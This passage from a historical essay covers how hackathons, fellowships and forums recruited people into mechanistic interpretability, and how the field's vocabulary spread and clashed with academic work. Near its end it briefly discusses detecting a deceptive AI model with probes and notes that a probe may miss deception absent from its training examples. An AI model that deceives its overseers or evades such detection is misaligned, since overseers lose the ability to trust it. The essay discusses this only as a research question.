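Some teams kept working for months afterwards, and at least four papers had appeared at conference workshops by the time EleutherAI wrote its retrospective in 2026. Most of the participants involved had not published before. The papers dealt with piano music, audio compression, hallucinations in language models, and how models that process both images and text handle spatial relations. Only the paper on hallucinations is presented as interpretable, so the programme brought people into AI research more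 clearly than into interpretability.

EleutherAI's 142 participants produced four papers, or one for every 36 people, compared with one for every five of Apart Research's fellows. But the fellows had passed more stages of selection and had four to six months of support, while EleutherAI's participants had five weeks. EleutherAI's numbers are more useful for judging recruitment because it reported how many people in the same group applied, started and finished.

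### What people say about their own careers

Joseph Miller went from a hackathon to a forum post about the "an" neuron and then to MATS. He was already working in alignment research when he joined the hackathon, and by late 2024 he was working full time on interpretability. In a testimonial for Apart Research, he said that its hackathons had helped him learn about the subject for the first time, find a collaborator and write his first research post. He thought they had "substantially accelerated / partly caused" his change of career.

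Other participants from the early events stayed. Miller's teammate, Clement Neo, was a research engineer at Singapore's AI safety institute by 2025 and supported Apart Research's projects part time. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who had studied loud facts at the first interpretability hackathon, became Apart's research director. He had a doctorate in physics and years of experience as an AI engineer, so he might well have entered the field without the hackathon.

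Philip Quirke had worked in IT and had no AI experience when he joined the fellowship, and he later led research at Martian, the company that builds routers. According to Apart Research, he has produced five papers and obtained $90,000 in grants. Apart Research said in 2025 that it had placed four people as research leads in a new interpretability team at Martian, one of the few placement figures it has given for this field alone. Luke Marks, another former fellow, estimated that the programme had put his career one and a half to two years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

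These accounts are useful because the people concerned know details that no survey would record. But none of them can observe the career they would have had without the programme, so Miller's "partly" is easier to believe than a figure in years. The organisations also chose which accounts to publish, and people who attended a hackathon and then lost interest had no reason to send one.

Charles R. W., a physicist who joined MATS soon after taking part in EleutherAI's programme, described a different kind of benefit. He told EleutherAI that the programme probably made the difference between looking like an aspiring researcher with a strong mathematical background and a "physicist bandwagoning to AI". Unlike teaching someone to do research, giving them a credential like this can change their career without adding anyone to the field. MATS has a limited number of places, so if he had not been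 accepted, somebody else might have been.

Funders seem to have encouraged organisations to collect such stories. After its difficulties in 2025, Apart Research said it was surprised by how much anecdotes mattered and regretted not using more of them in its grant applications.

### The funding crisis of 2025

In the spring of 2025 Apart Research announced that its money would run out in June. It asked for $954,800 to operate for another year, nearly three-quarters of it to pay eight staff. It could continue for three months with $238,700. With $120,000 it could keep some automated tools but would have to cut staff and all its programmes.

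A past donor who had given about $300 had attended a hackathon and valued it as an entry point to AI safety. The donor asked publicly why Apart Research was in this position, whether major funders had suddenly withdrawn, why there was no reserve and whether the organisation had hired too quickly. Another person suspected that Open Philanthropy had pulled out and that other funders had followed.

Apart Research denied this, saying that Open Philanthropy had never been its main funder and had not withdrawn any money, though it had given less than Apart Research hoped. The immediate cause was a rejection from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that was itself short of money. Apart Research said its application had been the second-highest rated of those its grant officer handled. This is the applicant's account of a private decision, but Apart Research also admitted mistakes. It had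 planned its growth by assuming that funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and it had treated good results under one grant as a sign that the next would follow.

In the same reply, Apart Research objected to its reputation as an organisation for undergraduates that mostly ran hackathons and focused on mechanistic interpretability. It said that most participants were graduate students or further along, and that 30% to 40% were mid-career technical professionals, though it had not double-checked these numbers. The staff spent most of their time on the fellowship. Many of the earliest papers were about interpretability because a former research director had specialised in it, but Apart had since moved on to subjects it considered neglected. This was reasonable for an organisation concerned with AI safety as a whole, but it left fewer openings for newcomers who wanted to study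 models' internals.

Apart Research survived, and by November 2025 its hackathons were larger than ever, though it had about four full-time staff, half as many as in the spring. In 2026 it split its work between a research division, which studies harmful manipulation by AI, and programmes for newcomers. In October 2026 its *About* page listed more than 8,700 participants, and it had scheduled two hackathons about AI agents, the *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) for November and the *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) for December.

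### Who was left out?

Apart Research aimed to choose people by the quality of their work. In 2024 it said that it disregarded CVs and discovered talented people from "underserved demographics". It has run events with partners on every inhabited continent, and by 2026 its programmes had included people of more than 120 nationalities. These facts show that people in many countries could take part, but not who made it through each stage. A breakdown of participants, fellows and placements by country, sex and previous education would show whether some groups were less likely than others to advance.

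There is little public information on whether these venues brought new people into the field. In November 2025 Apart Research acknowledged that it had done only limited tracking of participants at its local sites. Organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had told it about several career changes that were missing from its figures, so it may have undercounted its successes.

Time was probably a larger obstacle than admission. A weekend hackathon suits an engineer who can't leave a job, but it is harder for people who work weekends or look after children. Later steps take more time. One reader of Nanda's 2025 guide thanked him but said they probably wouldn't apply to MATS because they were busy with their children. They planned to keep learning in their own time and to spend time with the community online. A count of people who entered the field would not include this reader, though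 open guides and forums had clearly been useful to them.

Apart Research used to present remote, part-time work as its answer to this problem. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a profile of Apart Research's chief executive, describes the 2026 fellowship as full time, in person and six to eight weeks long, with San Francisco and Berlin as the listed locations. Working in the same room may well help people finish a paper faster, but the format excludes many who could have managed a few evenings a week from home. There were still part-time options that year. Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis* invited people to join small teams on software security, a subject not closely related to interpretability.

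People without contacts were also at a disadvantage. Nanda advises newcomers who want a mentor to get an introduction if possible, though he says an email from a stranger can work. When managers rely on references from people they know, someone who lives near other researchers or has been through MATS has an advantage over an equally good researcher without those connections. Public work reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because someone has to notice the work first.

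The route also offered little to academics who studied language models but did not follow the forums or chat servers. Doctoral students in computational linguistics, for example, did not need a weekend project to prove they could do research.

### What would show that a venue changed a career?

A convincing study would collect information about participants before the event. The sign-up form for the Swarm Alignment Hackathon covers people's current job, their experience of AI safety and whether they are open to new roles. After a year or two, Apart Research could contact everyone who signed up, including those who never submitted a project, to see whose work had changed. It would then know where each person started, but would still lack a comparison with similar people who did not take part.

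A programme with more applicants than places can create such a comparison by lottery. EleutherAI, which turned away more than 350 people in 2025, could have accepted the strongest applicants, rejected the weakest and drawn lots among the rest. Suppose a lottery admitted 50 of 100 similarly strong applicants. If 10 of those 50 were working in research two years later, the programme might seem from testimonials to have produced 10 researchers. But if 6 of the 50 who lost the lottery were also working in research, the best estimate of the programme's effect would be 4 additional researchers. With groups this small, a difference of 4 could easily be luck, so EleutherAI would need to combine the results of several years.

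Both groups would need to apply in the same year, because newcomers' tools are improving quickly. In 2025 Nanda noticed that his MATS participants had become much better within six months, and he attributed a good part of this to better language models. Someone who compared a new group with an older one could easily credit the teaching for gains that came from better software.

A lottery suits hackathons less well, since anyone can enter. Apart Research could instead draw lots among borderline teams for places in the Studio. This would measure the effect of the Studio's extra support, but not of the initial hackathon weekend.

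An increase in the number of researchers would not by itself show that the recruitment was worthwhile. By 2025 Nanda thought mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular relative to other AI safety work. He still wanted more people in the field, but in his guide he advises newcomers who care mainly about safety to consider more neglected areas first. On that view, a hackathon participant who spends a weekend learning about interpretability and then takes a job testing AI systems may be a success for AI safety, even though she would count as a loss in a study of interpretability careers.

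## How did these venues shape the field's words and habits?

Newcomers who joined through hackathons, chat servers and forums learned the field's vocabulary along with its techniques. People still disagree about what its best-known word, "mechanistic", means. In 2024 Jacob Andreas, an academic who works on language models, wrote on social media that he still did not fully understand what made some interpretability research "mechanistic". He said the label seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network.

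### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who quote Andreas, found that people use the word in four ways:

- The narrow technical meaning covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, which means showing how some of its internal values determine others on the way from input to output.
- The broad technical meaning covers any research that describes a model's internals.
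- The narrow cultural meaning covers any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- The broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

They assign a paper to a community by its lead authors' background. They count researchers who came to interpretability through AI alignment as part of the mechanistic community, and those with close ties to the ACL conferences as part of the older academic one.

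A November 2022 study by Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, fits all four meanings. It examined how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Anna giving Ben a book. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* explains the circuit the researchers found. Some attention heads detect that "Anna" appears twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it stops a third group of heads from attending to "Anna". The third group attends to the remaining name and copies it, so the model predicts "Ben". The evidence is causal because the researchers altered activations and observed how the output changed. It is also incomplete because, as Nanda points out, the method shows that some feature stops the heads from attending to the repeated name, but not what that feature is.

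A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for instance to distinguish sentences about the past from those about the present. If the probe is right 95% of the time, the activations contain information about tense, but the model may not use it. A researcher could check by removing the direction the probe relies on and seeing whether the model still chooses the right verb forms. Without a test like this, the probe is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense.

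The paper on ROME, the method for editing facts, is harder to classify. Its causal tracing experiments fit the narrow technical meaning. Nanda credited the paper with introducing activation patching, which he listed among the techniques of mechanistic interpretability, but he put ROME itself under "Non-MI Techniques". The difference between editing a model and understanding it could justify that choice, but it would not explain why the same list includes probing, which is used to find out what a model represents.

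Nanda did not claim that the boundary was sharp. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability "mostly feels distinct to me" in its culture, its taste in research and the kinds of evidence people care about, and he warned readers that he was biased. Applied to the three examples, the four meanings give these results:

| Meaning | Redwood's circuit study | A linear probe | The ROME paper |
|---|---|---|---|
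| Narrow technical | Yes | Only with a causal test | Yes, for the tracing |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Yes | Depends on who trained it | Not on Nanda's list |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition, under which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that induction heads, the field's standard example, would not meet this definition, because the usual account does not explain how a model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern. Nanda, however, lists induction heads as an end-to-end circuit. The two sides agree on what the heads do, but not on how much of the rest of the model an explanation must include.

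Written definitions of the word changed more slowly than its use. In 2021 Anthropic's researchers compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Barez, Chan and colleagues still described the field as reverse engineering in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their announcement of ICML's 2024 workshop. Nanda (2024) did the same in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published the same month, and said the field's core hypothesis is that models learn algorithms people can understand.

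According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many papers came to use "mechanistic interpretability" for any inspection of a model's internals, and few mentioned causality. They think this drift may have been inevitable, since reverse engineering a network requires looking inside it first. Chris Olah coined the term to exclude saliency methods, but the field now uses them again as one of its tools.

### Who coined the terms, and who spread them?

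The term "mechanistic interpretability" came from researchers at a company, and forum users then adopted it. Other terms originated and spread in different ways. The table gives the earliest use of each term cited in the field's own histories and guides, though earlier uses may well exist.

| Term | What it refers to | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Training a classifier on a model's activations | Academic papers on language models, from about 2016 |
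| Mechanistic interpretability | See above | OpenAI's Circuits articles, 2020 |
| Logit lens | Reading middle layers as if they were the last | LessWrong post, 2020 |
| Activation patching | Copying activations from one run into another | Technique: academic papers, 2020. Name: apparently Redwood's circuit study, 2022 |
| Induction head | A head that continues repeated sequences | Anthropic's reports, 2021–22 |
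| Superposition | Storing more features than there are dimensions | The Circuits group's reports; standard account from Anthropic, 2022 |
| Steering vector | A direction added to activations to change behaviour | Academic paper, 2022 |
| Causal scrubbing | Testing an explanation by swapping activations it treats as equivalent | Redwood's forum posts, 2022 |
| Activation steering | The use of such vectors | Forum posts, 2023 |
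| Pragmatic interpretability | Judging research by concrete tasks | Google DeepMind's forum post, 2025 |

Forum posts supplied four of these names, but in two cases academics had already tried something similar. The BERT paper anticipated the logit lens, and Subramani and colleagues wrote about steering vectors in 2022, a year before Alexander Turner and colleagues took up steering on LessWrong. Causal scrubbing is a better example of a name that came from a forum, since Redwood Research developed the method and published it there. Nanda described the write-up as a "100 page doc", a length few journals would have printed.

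The forums seem to have mattered more for spreading terms than for coining them. Anthropic's researchers could name a concept in a report, but other people had to learn what the name meant before they could use it, and forum explainers helped them learn. For example, *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, introduces superposition and then takes readers through one of Anthropic's early reports on transformers.

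A well-known laboratory could also spread an idea that somebody else had published first. Volunteers on the EleutherAI Discord released their sparse autoencoder paper shortly before Anthropic's report on the same method, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the "flurry" of work that followed to Anthropic's report. They list 11 follow-ups, all from 2024, and remark that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the whole community. Their account does not settle who deserves the credit, because the volunteers' paper may have influenced some of the same people, but it suggests that publishing openly and early was not enough to make that paper the standard reference.

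### Nanda's glossary

In late 2022 the field's terms were scattered across papers that mostly did not explain them to beginners. Nanda announced his glossary on the Alignment Forum, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer*, as an attempt at a "canonical source" for them. Readers could look up a single term or read the whole document for an overview of the field. If a term was missing, he suggested searching the web or the Alignment Forum. Introducing Nanda to podcast listeners a few months later, Filan (2023) mentioned that he was producing resources to help build the field.

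The entries do more than define terms. The one on ablation, for example, distinguishes three ways to delete an activation: setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or replacing it with its value on another input. A beginner who learned the word from this entry would also have learned why zero can be a bad choice. Nanda explains that if an activation always lies between 100 and 102, it may act as a constant for the rest of the model, and setting it to zero could break everything the model does, whether or not the activation mattered for the task. Several hackathon teams ran into versions of this problem.

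Nanda coined a few terms himself, including names for two kinds of superposition. In "bottleneck superposition" a model stores more features in a list of numbers than the list has entries. The smallest version of GPT-2 almost has to do this, because it has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and uses lists of only 768 numbers. In "neuron superposition" a model computes with more features than it has neurons. This seemed intuitively harder to Nanda, but he said he had no idea whether it is harder for models. The distinction lasted, but the second name seems to have caught on less well, since later theoretical notes on the subject use the term "computation in superposition" instead.

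*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, notes that the most accessible introductions to the field were still scattered across blogs and lists. Of the seven it cites, Olah was the sole or lead author of three and Nanda wrote another three. Newcomers on several continents were therefore learning much of the field's vocabulary from the same two people.

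These guides sometimes left out earlier work. The glossary credits activation patching to the ROME paper of 2022, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two academic groups, one led by Jesse Vig and the other by Atticus Geiger, had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe also found that popular tutorials tend to begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022, about when the Circuits group turned to language models. A student who trusted these guides would reasonably conclude that there was little earlier work to read.

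Nanda's glossary recommends surveys of probing, of research on BERT and of interpretability as a whole, and he repeatedly says that these areas are outside his expertise. But he describes non-mechanistic techniques as "less central", and a beginner with 200 hours to spend would probably skip them.

### Shared habits

People in these venues also shared ways of presenting research, notably saying how confident they are. For example, Nanda guesses that GPT-2 has backup heads because its developers randomly switched off parts of the model during training, which would teach it to cope when a part is missing. But he adds that such heads allegedly also appear in GPT-Neo, which was trained without this, and says he would love someone to investigate. The habit is older than interpretability research, since LessWrong's founders were rationalists who cared a great deal about stating beliefs with the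 right degree of confidence.

Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) shows how the habit could make informal knowledge public. It summarises discussions among researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, as well as some independent researchers. It is presented as the Conjecture team's own understanding of those discussions, not as a review of past work or a research agenda. Independent researchers could therefore learn what people at the laboratories were discussing. But some contributors were anonymous, so readers could not always know whose opinion they were reading.

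The habit of sharing notebooks, documents that combine explanations with runnable code, is harder to credit to the forums. Nanda linked many of his entries to example code, and hackathon teams started from similar material, but academics shared code too. The ROME paper came with a notebook that let people try causal tracing, and the paper on feature visualization, a method that generates images to activate a chosen neuron, also came with code. Hackathons and guides, however, gave notebooks to people who might never have opened the papers.

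Another typical negative result came from an attempt to apply feature visualization to language models. The method adjusts an image little by little, which works poorly on text because a token cannot change gradually into another one. Nanda links to what he calls a good write-up of the failed attempt, which could save time for anyone with the same idea.

Academics also had places for negative and unfinished work. In 2019 several papers, one of them co-written by Wiegreffe, examined the limits of attention maps as explanations of what a model does. The 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop received 66 submissions and accepted 29 full papers and 17 extended abstracts (Belinkov, Hao and colleagues, 2023). The abstracts were non-archival, meaning that they did not count as formal publications, so they suited work in progress. But a workshop like this happens once a year and organisers decide what gets in,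 whereas somebody with an interim result can post it on LessWrong the same evening.

Mathematicians have listed open problems for well over a century. Nanda's list was unusual in telling beginners how long each problem might take. Sharkey and colleagues later published a journal article on open problems, aimed at researchers. Several of these colleagues had been active in the informal venues, including Joseph Miller, who found the "an" neuron at a hackathon, Stephen Casper, who set the two interpretability challenges, and Stefan Heimersheim, who helped solve them.

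All these habits therefore existed elsewhere, but the venues brought them together and made them normal for people who had never worked in a laboratory or attended a conference. It is uncertain how common the habits were, because nobody has compared a sample of forum posts with a sample of papers, and the examples people remember are probably better than average.

### The charge of rediscovery

When the mechanistic community began submitting to academic conferences, researchers who had studied language models for years noticed that much of their own work was missing from the references. In 2023 Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi thought one newly reported ability was probably not new, and mentioned a 2014 paper on word meanings. Yonatan Belinkov, a professor at the Technion in Israel and a founder of BlackboxNLP, praised a paper by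 Andy Zou and colleagues on reading and controlling a model's representations, but regretted that it did not engage with about five years of earlier research. In 2024 a co-author of the same paper complained that the refusal team had not cited it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe collected these posts, and a handful of irritated remarks would not prove much by themselves. But they also compare the two literatures method by method, and this comparison is stronger evidence:

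- Academics were linking single neurons to sentiment, grammar and particular words from 2017 onwards, and many of these studies used causal interventions to check the results.
- A 2018 paper by Subramanian and colleagues used sparse codes to make the numbers that represent words easier to interpret, five years before sparse autoencoders became popular.
- From 2013, researchers were adding and subtracting the lists of numbers that represent words, a forerunner of adding a steering vector to activations.
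- By 2018, some probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a successful probe did not prove that a model had learned anything.

Participants in a 2023 LessWrong dialogue were right to bring up tests of sparse autoencoders on random networks, but academics had already been arguing for five years about what such tests can show.

The charge of repeating old ideas is weaker for circuits. Academics had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, but the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that it excited academic researchers too. They also concede that newcomers studying attention more often support their results with causal tests. The circuits approach was also new in computer vision, where it began. Repeating an old idea on a new kind of model can also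 be worthwhile. Subramanian's team worked with a fixed list of numbers for each word, so their results could not show whether sparse codes would work inside a transformer.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, reports the newcomers' reply that their detailed, mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. This fairly describes Redwood's circuit study, which explains one behaviour in far more detail than a probe could. The reply does not answer the complaint about citations, since a researcher can explain a model more deeply and still credit the tools' inventors. The newcomers may also have taken academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, when many academics did not know about the discussions there.

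Belinkov tried to bring the two groups together in a 2023 post, where he wrote "We are interested!" and asked mechanistic researchers to submit their work to language conferences, even if they disagreed with other approaches. That year's BlackboxNLP, in Singapore, invited some of them to a panel on mechanistic interpretability, where participants discussed the divide. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded that his community had started to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with specialised language venues, where people had similar goals and methods.

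In the slides for their talk at BlackboxNLP the year after the panel, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that members of the mechanistic community still rarely attended, despite the outreach. They also asked the audience to raise their hands if they identified with one community or the other, which suggests that the two had not yet merged.

Contact increased mostly at events outside both the forums and the language conferences. The organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop included Nanda and Mor Geva, an academic who studies language models. David Bau, one of ROME's developers, gave the opening talk. *Panel Discussion* (Viégas, Nanda and colleagues, 2024), held at a NeurIPS workshop on interventions in large models, included Nanda and Atticus Geiger, whose early work on activation patching was missing from the glossary. Some researchers with links to the mechanistic community had also begun to promote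 tools from linguistics.

Academics had practical reasons to adopt the newcomers' name, "mechanistic interpretability". Charities were funding the work, and a professor at Cornell Tech observed that prospective doctoral students were most excited about it. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who headed this part of their paper "We are all mechanistic now", also mention the free pizza at student societies. A year later, however, *Unboxing the Black Box* reported that academia had not broadly adopted the term. The two papers may describe different people, since a doctoral student looking for a supervisor has more reason to use a fashionable label than an established professor does.

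Histories of the field now cover more early work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review for people interested in AI safety, starts long before transformers and treats early academic research on neural networks, including Geoffrey Hinton's, as part of the foundation of mechanistic interpretability. Someone who started with this review would have a much longer reading list than someone who started with the tutorials of 2022.

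### What "mech interp" means in 2026

The older academic methods have gained respect within the mechanistic community. In 2022 Nanda listed probes as a non-mechanistic technique, but in his 2025 interview with Wiblin he counted them among the successes of mechanistic interpretability and said that they had beaten fancier methods. When his team at Google DeepMind announced its change of strategy that December, it noted that the field had no agreed definition and offered a broad one that easily includes probes: using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour.

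The 2026 LessWrong post *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?* warned newcomers reading "ancient texts" (anything from before 2024) that terms had changed meaning. It quoted Redwood's circuit study and one of Nanda's papers to show that "mech interp" once meant reverse engineering a network into parts that people could understand. By 2026, the post said, the term covered any technique that looks inside a model to understand, explain or predict what it does. People had started calling the original goal "ambitious mech interp", and the broad meaning roughly matched what they used to call "transparency techniques". The writer thought the change was reasonable.

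One reader asked whether people really used "mechanistic interpretability" for linear probes that had nothing to do with mechanisms, which the reader said would be "perverse". The reader wanted to keep the term for the study of mechanisms and use plain "interpretability" for all other work that involves looking at weights and activations. Somebody answered "Yep" and linked to the posters from that year's ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability. The reader accepted the usage but still found it annoying. Another commenter wished that everyone entering the field would read Saphra and Wiegreffe.

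Other writers use the words in the same way, though a few forum comments are not a survey of usage. yogesh, who criticised DeepMind's change of strategy, contrasts "ambitious" with "pragmatic" interpretability. In October 2026 a researcher in the field posted *Mech Interp is a La Croix of Actual Safety Research* after Casper had argued to them that mech interp was one of the least effective ways to make AI safe. The post parodies typical papers with lines such as "we found the cheating direction in llama". The writer assumes that such papers are mech interp, even though finding a direction does not reconstruct an algorithm.

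The change in what "mech interp" means matters most when people repeat old promises. Someone who wrote in 2022 that mech interp would let us detect a deceptive model may have been imagining a complete account of the model's algorithms that would expose any plan to deceive. A reader in 2026 may take the same sentence to mean a probe trained on examples of lying. The probe is a much weaker safeguard because it may miss a kind of deception that was absent from those examples, but researchers can already build one, which they can't yet do for the complete account.
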